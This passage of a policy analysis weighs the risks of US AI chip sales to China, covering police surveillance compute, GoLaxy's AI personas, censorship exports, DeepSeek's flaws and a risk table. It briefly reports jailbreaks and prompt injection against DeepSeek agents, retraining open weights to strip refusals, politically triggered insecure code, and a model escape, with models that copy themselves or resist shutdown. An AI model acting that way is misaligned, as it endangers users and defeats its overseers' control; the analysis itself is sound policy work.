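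The Urumqi centre is the best evidence that a shortage of computing power once limited surveillance. Sugon said that in 2018 the centre could connect to 10,000 video feeds but analyse only 1,000 at a time. If so, faster chips would have let the police watch more people at once. By 2019 the centre had Nvidia's V100, then an advanced AI chip. Sugon later told the New York Times that the surveillance systems had proved ineffective and that the centre had switched to other work, but state media still described it as a video-processing centre in September 2020.

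Since then, China has found more substitutes. Kondi searched about 420,000 projects approved in Xinjiang for mentions of data centres. In documents from 2024 and 2025, officials increasingly preferred Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though some projects still required compatibility with Nvidia or Intel products. Police may want compatibility because their older systems use American parts. Kondi warns against generalising from the report's case studies, and requiring compatibility does not prove that anyone bought an American chip.

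Companies also plan much larger purchases in the region. Bloomberg found 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that expected to use more than 115,000 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Decoder. The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips. One developer planned to lease its servers to Infinigence AI, which sells computing power. Companies may be building in Xinjiang for its plentiful land and electricity rather than to monitor the region, though the police could rent capacity there.

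Cheaper computing could still let the police watch many more people. They spent about $37,000 on stopping the Yangs' petitions. If a person writes 1,000 word-pieces a day, a model could read a year of that writing for about four cents of chip time, or about four dollars with the extensive reasoning assumed earlier. At those prices, police could afford to monitor people who had never protested, but they would still need officers to stop someone at a railway station.

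Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, expects AI agents to take over some police work. An agent could cancel the holiday of someone banned from travelling, or phone activists after a protest to warn them against joining another. Weber gives no example of a police force that already does this, and thinks officers would still have to approve each action. The danger is that they would approve almost everything without checking, as many officers in Xinjiang apparently did with much simpler software.

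### When would the police run short of chips?

By the earlier estimate, about 2,000 H200s could read a billion people's daily messages once. But a message often means little on its own. If the model reread the previous 2,000 word-pieces of a conversation every time someone sent a message of 20, it would need about a hundred times as many chips, or some 200,000. That is about 7% of all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, and half of what CNAS expected Huawei to make in 2026. Operators could avoid much of this computation by storing earlier results, but they would need a lot of fast memory, which is also scarce.

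At that scale, the police would compete for chips with companies that need them to serve customers. They would probably use a small model to pick out one person in a hundred and read only those people's conversations closely. Closely reading the conversations of those ten million people would take about 2,000 chips. By comparison, police put an estimated 55,000 to 110,000 people under residential surveillance over the past decade, according to Kang. With 20,000 chips, they could follow the conversations of 100 million people. More chips would let the police give much of the population the kind of attention they now give known troublemakers.

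Imported chips could add to the police's computing power indirectly. If Alibaba served its customers with H200s, it would need fewer Huawei chips, and the police could buy or rent the ones it didn't use.

A technical document from a police data centre could show whether this limit matters in practice, if it gave the share of messages the models read and why they did not read the rest. Comparing provinces before and after large deliveries of chips would be even more useful. If police in the provinces with new chips began questioning many more people about private messages, while police elsewhere did not, the chips would be a likely cause. If police had idle chips but kept hiring people to read messages, they would be short of something else, such as good models. In 2025 Chinese companies were still advertising for content reviewers who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that weak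 models are a bigger obstacle in those languages than a shortage of chips.

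## What happens to societies outside the rival country?

Chinese AI reaches people abroad through propaganda, the surveillance and censorship systems their governments buy, the models and apps they use, and the Chinese companies they compete with. The best-documented harm comes from censorship equipment and the harassment of exiles, which need few AI chips. Supplying AI models to the rest of the world takes far more chips, but most of the harm critics fear from it remains unproven.

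### GoLaxy's invented people

In an influence operation, a government or its contractor tries to sway people without revealing who is speaking. This used to take many writers, and China lacked enough people with strong foreign-language skills. A language model can write in dozens of languages and tailor each message to its reader.

GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences, planned to automate much of this work. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University, published internal papers that an employee unhappy with pay and conditions had apparently leaked. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the company collects posts from social networks, works out what a person believes, and creates a persona, a fake user with a consistent character, to suit that person. A language model writes the persona's posts and adapts them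 to the replies.

According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), GoLaxy took in 1.8 million articles a day from WeChat, along with four million posts from X. GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. Reading these articles and posts takes little computing power. If the X figure is also daily, and an article averages 1,500 tokens and a post 50, six H200s could keep up at the rate calculated earlier.

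GoLaxy's impact is much less clear. During the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 security law, it identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down the opposition. A month before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions among voters. The ruling party, which Beijing opposes, stayed in power but came out weaker, and experts disagree about whether the campaign contributed to this. GoLaxy also used fake Facebook accounts to build support for China's Covid lockdowns, which public opposition later forced the government to abandon. Former US officials saw no evidence that the company had run a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to elections.

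It is unclear whether DeepSeek's model already runs these personas, although The Record's account gives that impression. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek was well known, and The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy's system had ever written and sent propaganda automatically. *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund study (Ohlberg, 2026), concludes that fully automatic systems are still mostly in testing.

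Ohlberg describes GoLaxy as part of a large industry that mainly serves customers inside China. Since 2016, Beijing has required government offices at every level to respond quickly to online complaints, so courts, hospitals and tax bureaus pay companies to monitor the internet for complaints. Working abroad is harder because these companies cannot order Facebook to delete a critic's posts, and Facebook looks for fake accounts. To avoid detection, each GoLaxy persona posts from a single device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone. Ten thousand personas would therefore need many devices and addresses, no matter how many AI chips GoLaxy had.

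The company also complained of a shortage of money. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) puts the company's 2022 valuation at $44.2 million, less than the price of 900 smuggled H100s. But it does have a friendly source of computers in Sugon, an investor that supplied the police computing centre in Urumqi.

### How many people does the propaganda reach?

OpenAI regularly reports on influence operations it has banned from ChatGPT and rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform) to 6. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

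| Operation | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | Short comments and cartoons criticising US policy | 1 |
| "Fish Food" | Russia | Posts for accounts, some with many followers | High 3 |
| "No Bell" | Russia | Articles that African news sites published | Low 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Russia | Internal reports to a superior | 5 |

Dark Clark, the most successful operation, made little visible use of AI in its propaganda. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use ChatGPT to write campaign material. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

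In Fish Food, one user generated seven posts with a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. The model had written both posts, so the difference probably came from the size of each account's existing audience.

Chinese operators have struggled to find an audience. In October 2025 a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching videos on YouTube, none with more than four views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

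The same user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. If each post had 100 word-pieces and an H200 generates text at a tenth of the speed at which it processes input, which is a cautious assumption, a single chip could produce all 50,000 posts in about two and a half hours. More chips would have let the unit produce more posts, but few people would have shared or commented on them.

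Private conversations would take more computing power. Suppose personas sent each of Taiwan's 23 million people 20 messages a day, each 50 word-pieces long, and the model processed 2,000 word-pieces of earlier conversation for every message. This would take about 2,300 H200s. China already has far more computing power than that, but its operators would also need millions of accounts that Taiwanese users trusted.

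These cases may understate the danger because, as with hacking, American companies cannot see what a unit does with a model on its own machines, and the campaigns that investigators find may be the clumsiest. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres, and one of the Chinese campaigns in its June 2026 report blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, a complaint that many Americans make sincerely. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the campaign had exploited existing worries, and it found no sign that the campaign had changed public opinion.

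Both Chinese campaigns in that report used an American AI model for their writing, but other networks barely need AI. Tech Policy Press describes a China-based network aimed at Taiwan that apparently coordinated its accounts by hand and spent $15,000 on advertisements before Meta removed it.

### Pursuing exiles

Fake accounts are harder to ignore for the people they attack than for their audience. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi also asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. These reports mentioned more than 100 tactics and claimed 300 operators in one province alone.

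Operators spread a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. According to the user, they also posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

OpenAI could not confirm all of the claims, and officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors, but some claims match outside evidence. Voice of America reported on the false obituaries in 2023. By November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and imitations of it appeared at the top of search results. The user also claimed that some dissidents had stopped posting because of the harassment. In 2023, the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of similar campaigns against people living in the United States.

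Much of this work is manual, and the false obituaries predate the Chinese models now used to help with it. The reports mentioned tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on local machines, and described using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. At the rates used earlier for people inside China, about 20 H200s could run a close analysis of everything that 100,000 exiles write. Other government users asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of "high-risk" people connected to the Uyghurs. A chip shortage would hardly protect anyone on such a list, because tracking so few people would take few chips.

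American companies sell comparable monitoring tools. Dataminr, for example, alerts police forces to events it detects on social media. In the Chinese reports, the false court papers and threats to relatives come from the police themselves and do not depend on a software supplier.

### Selling the Great Firewall

Governments can also buy equipment to censor their own citizens. One seller is Geedge Networks, which the designer of China's national internet filter helped found in 2018. A large leak in September 2025 revealed its business, and InterSecLab, a digital-security research group, found customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unidentified country.

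The equipment sits at the few central exchanges that a country's internet traffic passes through. It reads the destination of each packet of data and looks for patterns in the packets' size and timing. Encryption hides a packet's contents but often not these patterns, so the equipment can identify many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get round censorship. It can then block or slow the connection, or list the people who use it.

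In Myanmar, whose army seized power in 2021, operators monitor up to 81 million connections at once, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. One phone can open dozens of connections, so this does not mean 81 million people are monitored. Lantern (2025), which makes software for avoiding censorship, cites measurements showing that the VPN tool Psiphon was "highly limited" in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025. These measurements are good evidence of harm to the public, but they cannot by themselves show which machine blocked the traffic.

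Geedge's employees in China manage the system remotely. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that they also share data about internet users in customer countries with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A government that buys the system to watch its citizens may therefore let China watch them too. The Jamestown Foundation adds that software updates can give foreign customers features that Geedge first tested in places such as Xinjiang.

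Very little of this needs advanced AI chips. Packet inspection runs mostly on ordinary servers and network processors. In Pakistan, Geedge reportedly reused hardware from Sandvine, which had supplied the previous system and left in 2023. Sandvine was a Canadian company then under American ownership. Other Western companies have also helped Geedge. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) describes links to European firms, including the French group Thales, which says it "has nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product. Amnesty International has identified the American company Niagara Networks as a hardware supplier for the Pakistani system.

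China is also the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. American companies compete in parts of this market. Clearview AI, for example, sells face-search software to police. A ban on selling H200s to China would not affect most of the equipment sold in this market, just as it would not affect most of Geedge's.

### What does it mean to rely on a Chinese model?

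A foreign company can use a Chinese model through the developer's app or online service, or download the model and run it elsewhere. These two options carry very different privacy risks.

DeepSeek stores the questions and files of people who use its app in China, according to its privacy policy. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China claimed that the data passes through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Security researchers had found code linked to China Mobile on DeepSeek's login page, but saw no data go to the company when they tested logins from North America. Once the data is in China, the country's intelligence law can oblige DeepSeek to hand it over, though there is no public case of this happening to a foreign user. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers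 does not send its data to DeepSeek.

Downloading a model does not remove faults in the model itself. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". The researchers sent each of the 121 versions of every task five times, making 30,250 requests in all. Another AI model graded the code for security, and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had checked.

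Without any added description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase of 43%, although CrowdStrike's headline figure is "up to 50%". The Tibet version had 250 answers, so about 68 had severe flaws, compared with about 48 at the 19% baseline. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike made 120. The Tibet result is therefore weak by itself, but the finding is more convincing because mentions of Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

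R1 also refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer. In a separate trial, a website it built for a Uyghur community group left the administrator's page and users' personal data open to anyone. A site it built for football fans had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike does not know the cause and thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line accidentally taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and so to respond badly when a prompt mentions them. Other models may have biases of their own. Lawfare, a national-security website, considers the concern about Chinese models justified. CrowdStrike found a fault in R1, a January 2025 model, but did not look for programs in use that had exposed anyone. The people most at risk would be exiles who use a Chinese model to build their own websites.

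Official tests have found more general weaknesses. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. An attacker might hide such an instruction in an email that the agent reads. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek complied with 94% of harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Thieves and spies from any country could exploit these weaknesses.

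DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers on politically sensitive questions. How much of this foreign readers see depends on the language they use. When CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so Chinese speakers abroad would get the most censored answers. No one has shown how much such answers change what people believe.

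CAISI, which ran the tests, is part of a government that wants American models to win. Announcing the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI. The measurements may be sound, but they have not reached the public very quickly. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government.

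People have kept using DeepSeek's models despite these faults. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The newer V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models when CAISI tested it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The model is free, and its performance is good enough for many businesses.

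Dependence on American models has risks too. Washington can order American companies to hand over foreigners' data, and an order it issued in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Beijing could likewise cut foreigners off from DeepSeek's online service, but it could not take back a model they had already downloaded.

This effect of Chinese AI on other societies depends on chips more than any other. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and serving it to foreign users can take many more. If 100 million people abroad each received 5,000 word-pieces a day, about 10,000 H200s could generate them at the cautious speed assumed above. If agents raised the amount fiftyfold, it would take about half a million. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu were rationing their services, raising prices and suffering outages because they lacked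 computing power. More imported chips would help such companies keep foreign customers and keep those customers' data flowing into China. Without the chips, those customers could still download the models and run them in other countries, often on American hardware.

### Fishing with better software

Chinese companies can also use AI to compete with people who have no comparable tools. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese fishing fleets off West Africa and in the Pacific have begun using "intelligent fishing platforms" developed by Chinese companies and research institutes.

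Finding fish more reliably saves fuel and time, an ordinary commercial benefit. But it could also help a large foreign fleet catch more of the fish that small local boats depend on, especially where the coastal state has few patrol ships. The researchers identified several vessels with these platforms in the waters of countries such as Mauritania and Vanuatu, where Chinese fishing has often been linked to illegal incidents. One of the vessels had been implicated in an incident.

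That shows the software is used where local fishers are vulnerable, but not how much of their loss comes from the software rather than the size of the fleet, its subsidies or illegal fishing. Records of local catches before and after the fleet adopted the software would help, if they also covered nearby waters where Chinese boats fished without it.

A shortage of AI chips would probably make little difference to these fleets. Forecasting where fish will gather is similar to forecasting the weather, and Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a global weather model, on 32 AI chips in about four weeks. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. The American satellite company Maxar has also sold fishing forecasts to commercial fleets, so the technology is not new or unique to China. Coastal states would gain more from patrols and from licences that limit the total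 catch than from restricting the chips.

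## Which risks are most often overlooked?

Most American arguments about chip exports concern the Chinese army and smuggling. A risk counts as overlooked here if it has a clear mechanism and at least some evidence, the licence conditions of January 2026 don't address it, and the senators who questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026 hardly raised it.

The licence conditions are public, so that part of the test is easy to apply. The hearing is harder to judge because a senator may have asked about something that journalists did not report. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), the main subjects were the possible diversion of chips to China, national security and Huang's relationship with President Trump. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's chairman,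 Tim Scott, opened the hearing with a warning about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. People can also disagree about how much of a risk a condition must cover before it counts as addressed, so another author could reasonably draw up a different list.

| Risk | January 2026 conditions | December 2026 hearing | Overlooked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police work by contractors and prisons | Bar the police, but not most contractors or prisons | Concern centred on military use | Yes |
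| Chips that stay in use after relations worsen | Nothing on return or disabling | Concern centred on stopping new deliveries | Yes |
| Private misuse of open-weight models | Some limits on passing on parameters, no safety tests | Not a main subject | Yes |
| Accidents in a race between developers | Nothing | Not a main subject | Yes |
| AI that misreads a crisis | Bar military users only | Not a main subject | Yes |
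| The exporting country's own conflicts of interest | Nothing | A main subject, but mostly about one executive | Partly |
| Chips lost to other customers | Two conditions protect American buyers | Not a main subject | Partly |

### Police work by contractors and prisons

The January rule restricts police access to licensed chips more than its military wording suggests. It bars "military end users", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines to include national police and government intelligence organisations. Lawyers at Miller & Chevalier presume that this covers the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, and the Ministry of State Security.

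It is less clear whether a city's police count as national. The law firm Steptoe understood official guidance to generally exclude provincial and municipal forces. But the December 2021 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that in China, national police authority extends from the ministry down to all subordinate bureaus. On that reading, a county police station in Xinjiang may not buy or rent a licensed H200 even to do its payroll, because the ban depends on who the user is.

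The definition of a military end user can leave out companies and institutions that do similar work to the police but are not police. A company meets the definition only if it supports "military end uses", which involve weapons and other military items, not surveillance. A company that analyses street video for the police is therefore not covered unless it also does military work, though it may be on the Entity List. Most Chinese prisons are probably not covered either, since the Ministry of Justice runs them.

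Suppose a surveillance contractor rents 200 H200s from a licensed cloud company, which by the earlier estimate is enough to convert every face that the Skynet cameras record. The contractor is not allowed to let the police log in to the chips or to a model trained on them. But no condition clearly forbids it from processing the video itself and sending the police a list of names every morning. BIS defines the end user as whoever ultimately uses the exported item, and the police would use only the list. BIS could argue that the chips were really "for" the police, but it might not succeed.

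As a remedy, BIS proposed a new category of "foreign-security end users" in July 2024, described in Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). It would cover bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and anyone who performs such functions for them. The proposal mentions data centres, forensic laboratories, prisons, labour camps and re-education facilities. Exporters would need a licence to send these end users any item on the US control list, and officials would normally refuse if the risk to human rights was unacceptable.

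The proposal is still not law. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), six members of Congress, three from each party, asked the Commerce Department to finish it. They also want foreign surveillance companies to swear to their American suppliers that they have no security agency clients outside a list of trusted countries. Many of the gaps the members describe concern consulting services and goods that need no licence, so the rule would matter well beyond AI chips.

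BIS can already refuse a licence on human-rights grounds without the new category. Since October 2020 its officials have considered human rights when they review exports controlled for any reason, and by July 2024 they had put 103 organisations on the Entity List for such reasons. But this depends on officials asking the right questions about each buyer's customers, and outsiders cannot see whether they do. The list also changes slowly. BIS added nobody in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. It also suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year from November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). That rule had extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they owned at least half.

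The legal gap is well established, because anyone can see it in the definitions. There is no public evidence that a contractor has used licensed H200s for the police, and most police work needs few such chips.

### Chips that stay in use after relations worsen

The US government cannot recover H200s that have already been delivered, though it can stop further shipments. None of the January conditions requires a buyer to return chips or lets Nvidia disable them. Hiscott (2025), in *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, points out that American companies have no control over chips once they have sold them. She quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who generally favours exports, on the "bipartisan and broad concern about what can happen to these GPUs" inside China. Krishnan made the remark in 2025 about the weaker H20.

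American policy changes much faster than chips wear out. In 2025 Washington reversed its ban on the H20 after about three months and suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks of introducing it. But in April 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University was still renting A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. If the H200s that reached China in the autumn of 2026 also stay useful for six years, they will still be working in 2032, under another American president and perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan.

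The permanence of a chip sale matters more for work such as reading a population's messages than for the race to build the best model, because the police don't need the world's best model. Old chips quickly lose value in that race. If the world's stock triples every year, a million H200s will shrink from about 5% of it to 0.2% in three years. For a fixed task, though, the same chips become more useful as software improves. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 23-fold in three years (2^4.5). A million H200s could then train a model that would take 23 million of them today.

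A chip keeps working after its maker withdraws support. Nvidia has argued that second-hand chips are of little use without its support and software, which is partly right because a large cluster needs spare parts and skilled maintenance.

Hiscott's alternative is to rent out chips in American or allied data centres. The operator could check customers, watch for forbidden uses and cut off access immediately. But customers with something to hide would avoid this service, and Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology. A remote off switch inside exported chips would meet similar resistance. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspicions of hidden access to the H20, so a chip that Washington could openly disable might find few buyers in China.

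There is strong evidence that exported hardware outlasts the policy that allowed it. How much harm this does depends on whether relations between the two states get worse, and predictions about that are only guesses.

### Private misuse of open-weight models

A Chinese company could train a better model on H200s and publish its parameters. A few of the people who download the model will want help with a crime. Anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer cannot see this or take the model back. The danger here comes from private individuals who may have no connection to China.

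The January rule regulates the chips far more closely than what people make with them. It requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment of H200s but does not require anyone to test the models trained on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's limits on transferring a model's parameters do not depend on how dangerous the model is.

Recent tests show weak safeguards and growing ability. The DeepSeek model that the American government tested in 2025 complied with nearly all disguised harmful requests, and Kimi K3 sometimes broke into a simulated company network in 2026. Once a developer publishes such a model, anyone who can rent a few servers gets the same ability.

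Biology is the most serious case because one person could harm a great many others. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI has kept o3's parameters private, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro is free and was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. If its knowledge of biology lags by a similar amount, it at least matches o3's knowledge of virology.

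Knowing the answers is still a long way from making a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, draws on other people's research to predict in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the best models will guide even groups with modest resources through the main stages of making one. Abiri also points to protections outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used, so screening would help against misuse of American models as well as Chinese ones.

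Chip exports probably affect when a dangerous ability becomes freely available more than whether it does. If Chinese open models reach that ability eight months after the best closed models, even exports that closed the whole gap would make it freely available only eight months sooner. Those months could matter if laboratories and DNA companies were using them to prepare. But American companies also publish open-weight models, which a limit on chips for China would not restrict.

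There is good evidence that people can get round the safeguards of open-weight models, and fairly good evidence that the models can help with hacking. The evidence on biology comes mainly from tests of knowledge, which are weak evidence of whether an untrained person could succeed in a laboratory.

### Accidents in a race between developers

An AI system can do great damage without anyone intending it. In a worse accident than the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, a model might copy itself to other machines or resist attempts to shut it down. Developers test for such behaviour before release, but testing takes time and compute, and a company that fears falling behind its competitors may cut it short.

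More chips for China would put more companies among the leading AI developers. Suppose each leading developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is about 5% a year, and with ten it is nearly 10%. If the extra competition also makes each of the ten less careful and doubles its risk, the chance rises to about 18%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows how the effects of more developers and more pressure on each one multiply.

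Abiri disputes the idea that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that the resulting lead does not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Every country then faces the same dangers with fewer protections. His argument is also a problem for supporters of export controls, because if abilities spread that fast, withholding chips may gain only months too.

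Chinese developers may also have an incentive to put censorship ahead of preventing accidents. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) argues that the Chinese government defines AI safety in a way that puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. A company that has to prove its model does not discuss the Tiananmen crackdown may have less time to check whether the model deceives its operators. This does not show that Chinese companies neglect the risk of accidents, and the government has a reason to prevent them, since an accident in China would endanger it too.

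There is a good case that chip exports make little difference here. The fiercest competition is between American companies, which already have most of the world's compute and would keep racing even if China had no chips. The escape in July happened at one of these companies. A chip shortage could also make Chinese companies less careful, since a lab short of compute may cut safety tests before it cuts training.

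Exports could still narrow a lead that American companies might otherwise use to slow down. Rhodium Group estimates that tight controls would double America's lead in computing power in 2027, but it is doubtful that companies would use that lead to be more cautious. This risk has the weakest evidence of any in the table, as it rests on reasoning about incentives and a few incidents that did not involve exported chips.

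### AI that misreads a crisis

In a crisis, governments often communicate through actions. They move a ship, recall an ambassador or cancel an exercise, and expect experienced people on the other side to understand the message. If software interprets those actions first, those people may receive a different message from the one intended.

PLA units have asked for systems that take in huge amounts of public information to support strategic decisions. Researchers at CSET warn that growing reliance on AI to interpret world events could complicate the ways states have kept crises from escalating. The researchers want the US government to rethink how it sends military signals.

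Rare events are hard to predict even with a very accurate system. Suppose software checks every day whether the other side is preparing an attack, and it detects 99% of real preparations and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If one day in a thousand is dangerous, the software will raise about eleven alarms over a thousand days, and about ten of them will be false.

The danger grows when both sides use such software. A false alarm in Beijing might lead the PLA to put its missile forces on alert. American software would then detect a real change in Chinese behaviour and report it as a possible preparation for war. Each system would be reacting correctly to the other side's response, although neither government had planned a war. Forgeries could start the same process, because a system that reads public sources will take in other people's fakes along with the news. CSET also found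 requests for tools that generate deepfakes.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to think and judged the report to be false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. A future officer could have less time and less freedom to disagree if the software also recommended a response and the officer's superiors trusted it more than they trusted the officer.

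The January conditions would stop the PLA from using licensed chips for this purpose. But a foreign ministry that analyses other states' intentions does not appear to be a military end user, so it could probably rent them. Neither would need many, because at the rate given earlier, a few H200s can process all the broadcasts and statements that such a system would use. Export limits could not keep so few chips from reaching them.

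AI could also make misunderstandings less likely. It can translate a speech in full, compare it with years of earlier ones and show an anxious leader that the same military exercise takes place every spring. People have often misread crises without AI. CSET recommends talks with China on the responsible use of these systems. It doubts that the two countries will accept binding commitments, but thinks they could agree on minimum technical standards. For example, they could promise that an officer will telephone the other side before acting on a software warning.

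The purchase notices are solid evidence that the PLA wants such software, but they don't show how much commanders would rely on its results. Other armies, including America's, are buying similar systems, so the risk does not come from China alone.

### The exporting country's conflicts of interest

The US government decides whether a chip sale is safe and also earns money from it. A 25% share of the $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold to China in the autumn quarter would be $600 million, and the same share of a million H200s at $30,000 each would be $7.5 billion. When the H200 sales were announced, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the commerce secretary to testify about them, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

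These sums are probably too small to sway a president. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so even $7.5 billion would add only 0.15%. The payment may do more harm abroad. Washington wants the Dutch government to give up some of ASML's sales to China for common security, which is harder to ask while Washington collects a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's sales there.

The seller's political influence may matter more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and, separately, Republican senators on 3 December 2025, amid what Fortune (2025) described as intensifying lobbying by technology companies. Trump announced the H200 sales the following week. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Warren complained that Huang had found time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida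 club, but not for a public hearing in June 2026.

The government also has influence over Nvidia. Huang lost his post as chief executive for less than two weeks in November 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Trump had called him twice during this time, and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. So members of the government that licenses Nvidia's exports took an interest in who ran the company. An official with doubts about an Nvidia application might reasonably wonder whether raising them would be welcome.

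None of this proves that lobbying changed a decision. Companies are allowed to lobby, and Trump may have approved the sales because he accepted Huang's argument that the world should build AI on American technology. Records of what BIS analysts advised before each decision would show whether political leaders overruled them.

Nvidia's staff are also attractive targets for foreign intelligence because they know which customers are buying, when chips will be available and how location checks work. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang lost his post after reports of affairs, one of them with a woman allegedly linked to Chinese spy agencies. She is Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang says he does not believe she was a spy, and China rejects the claim. A Justice Department official said the department had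 no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The harshest criticism of the Senate hearing appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, where Liu's *Absurd questions, political witch hunt* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who compared the hearing to the McCarthy era.

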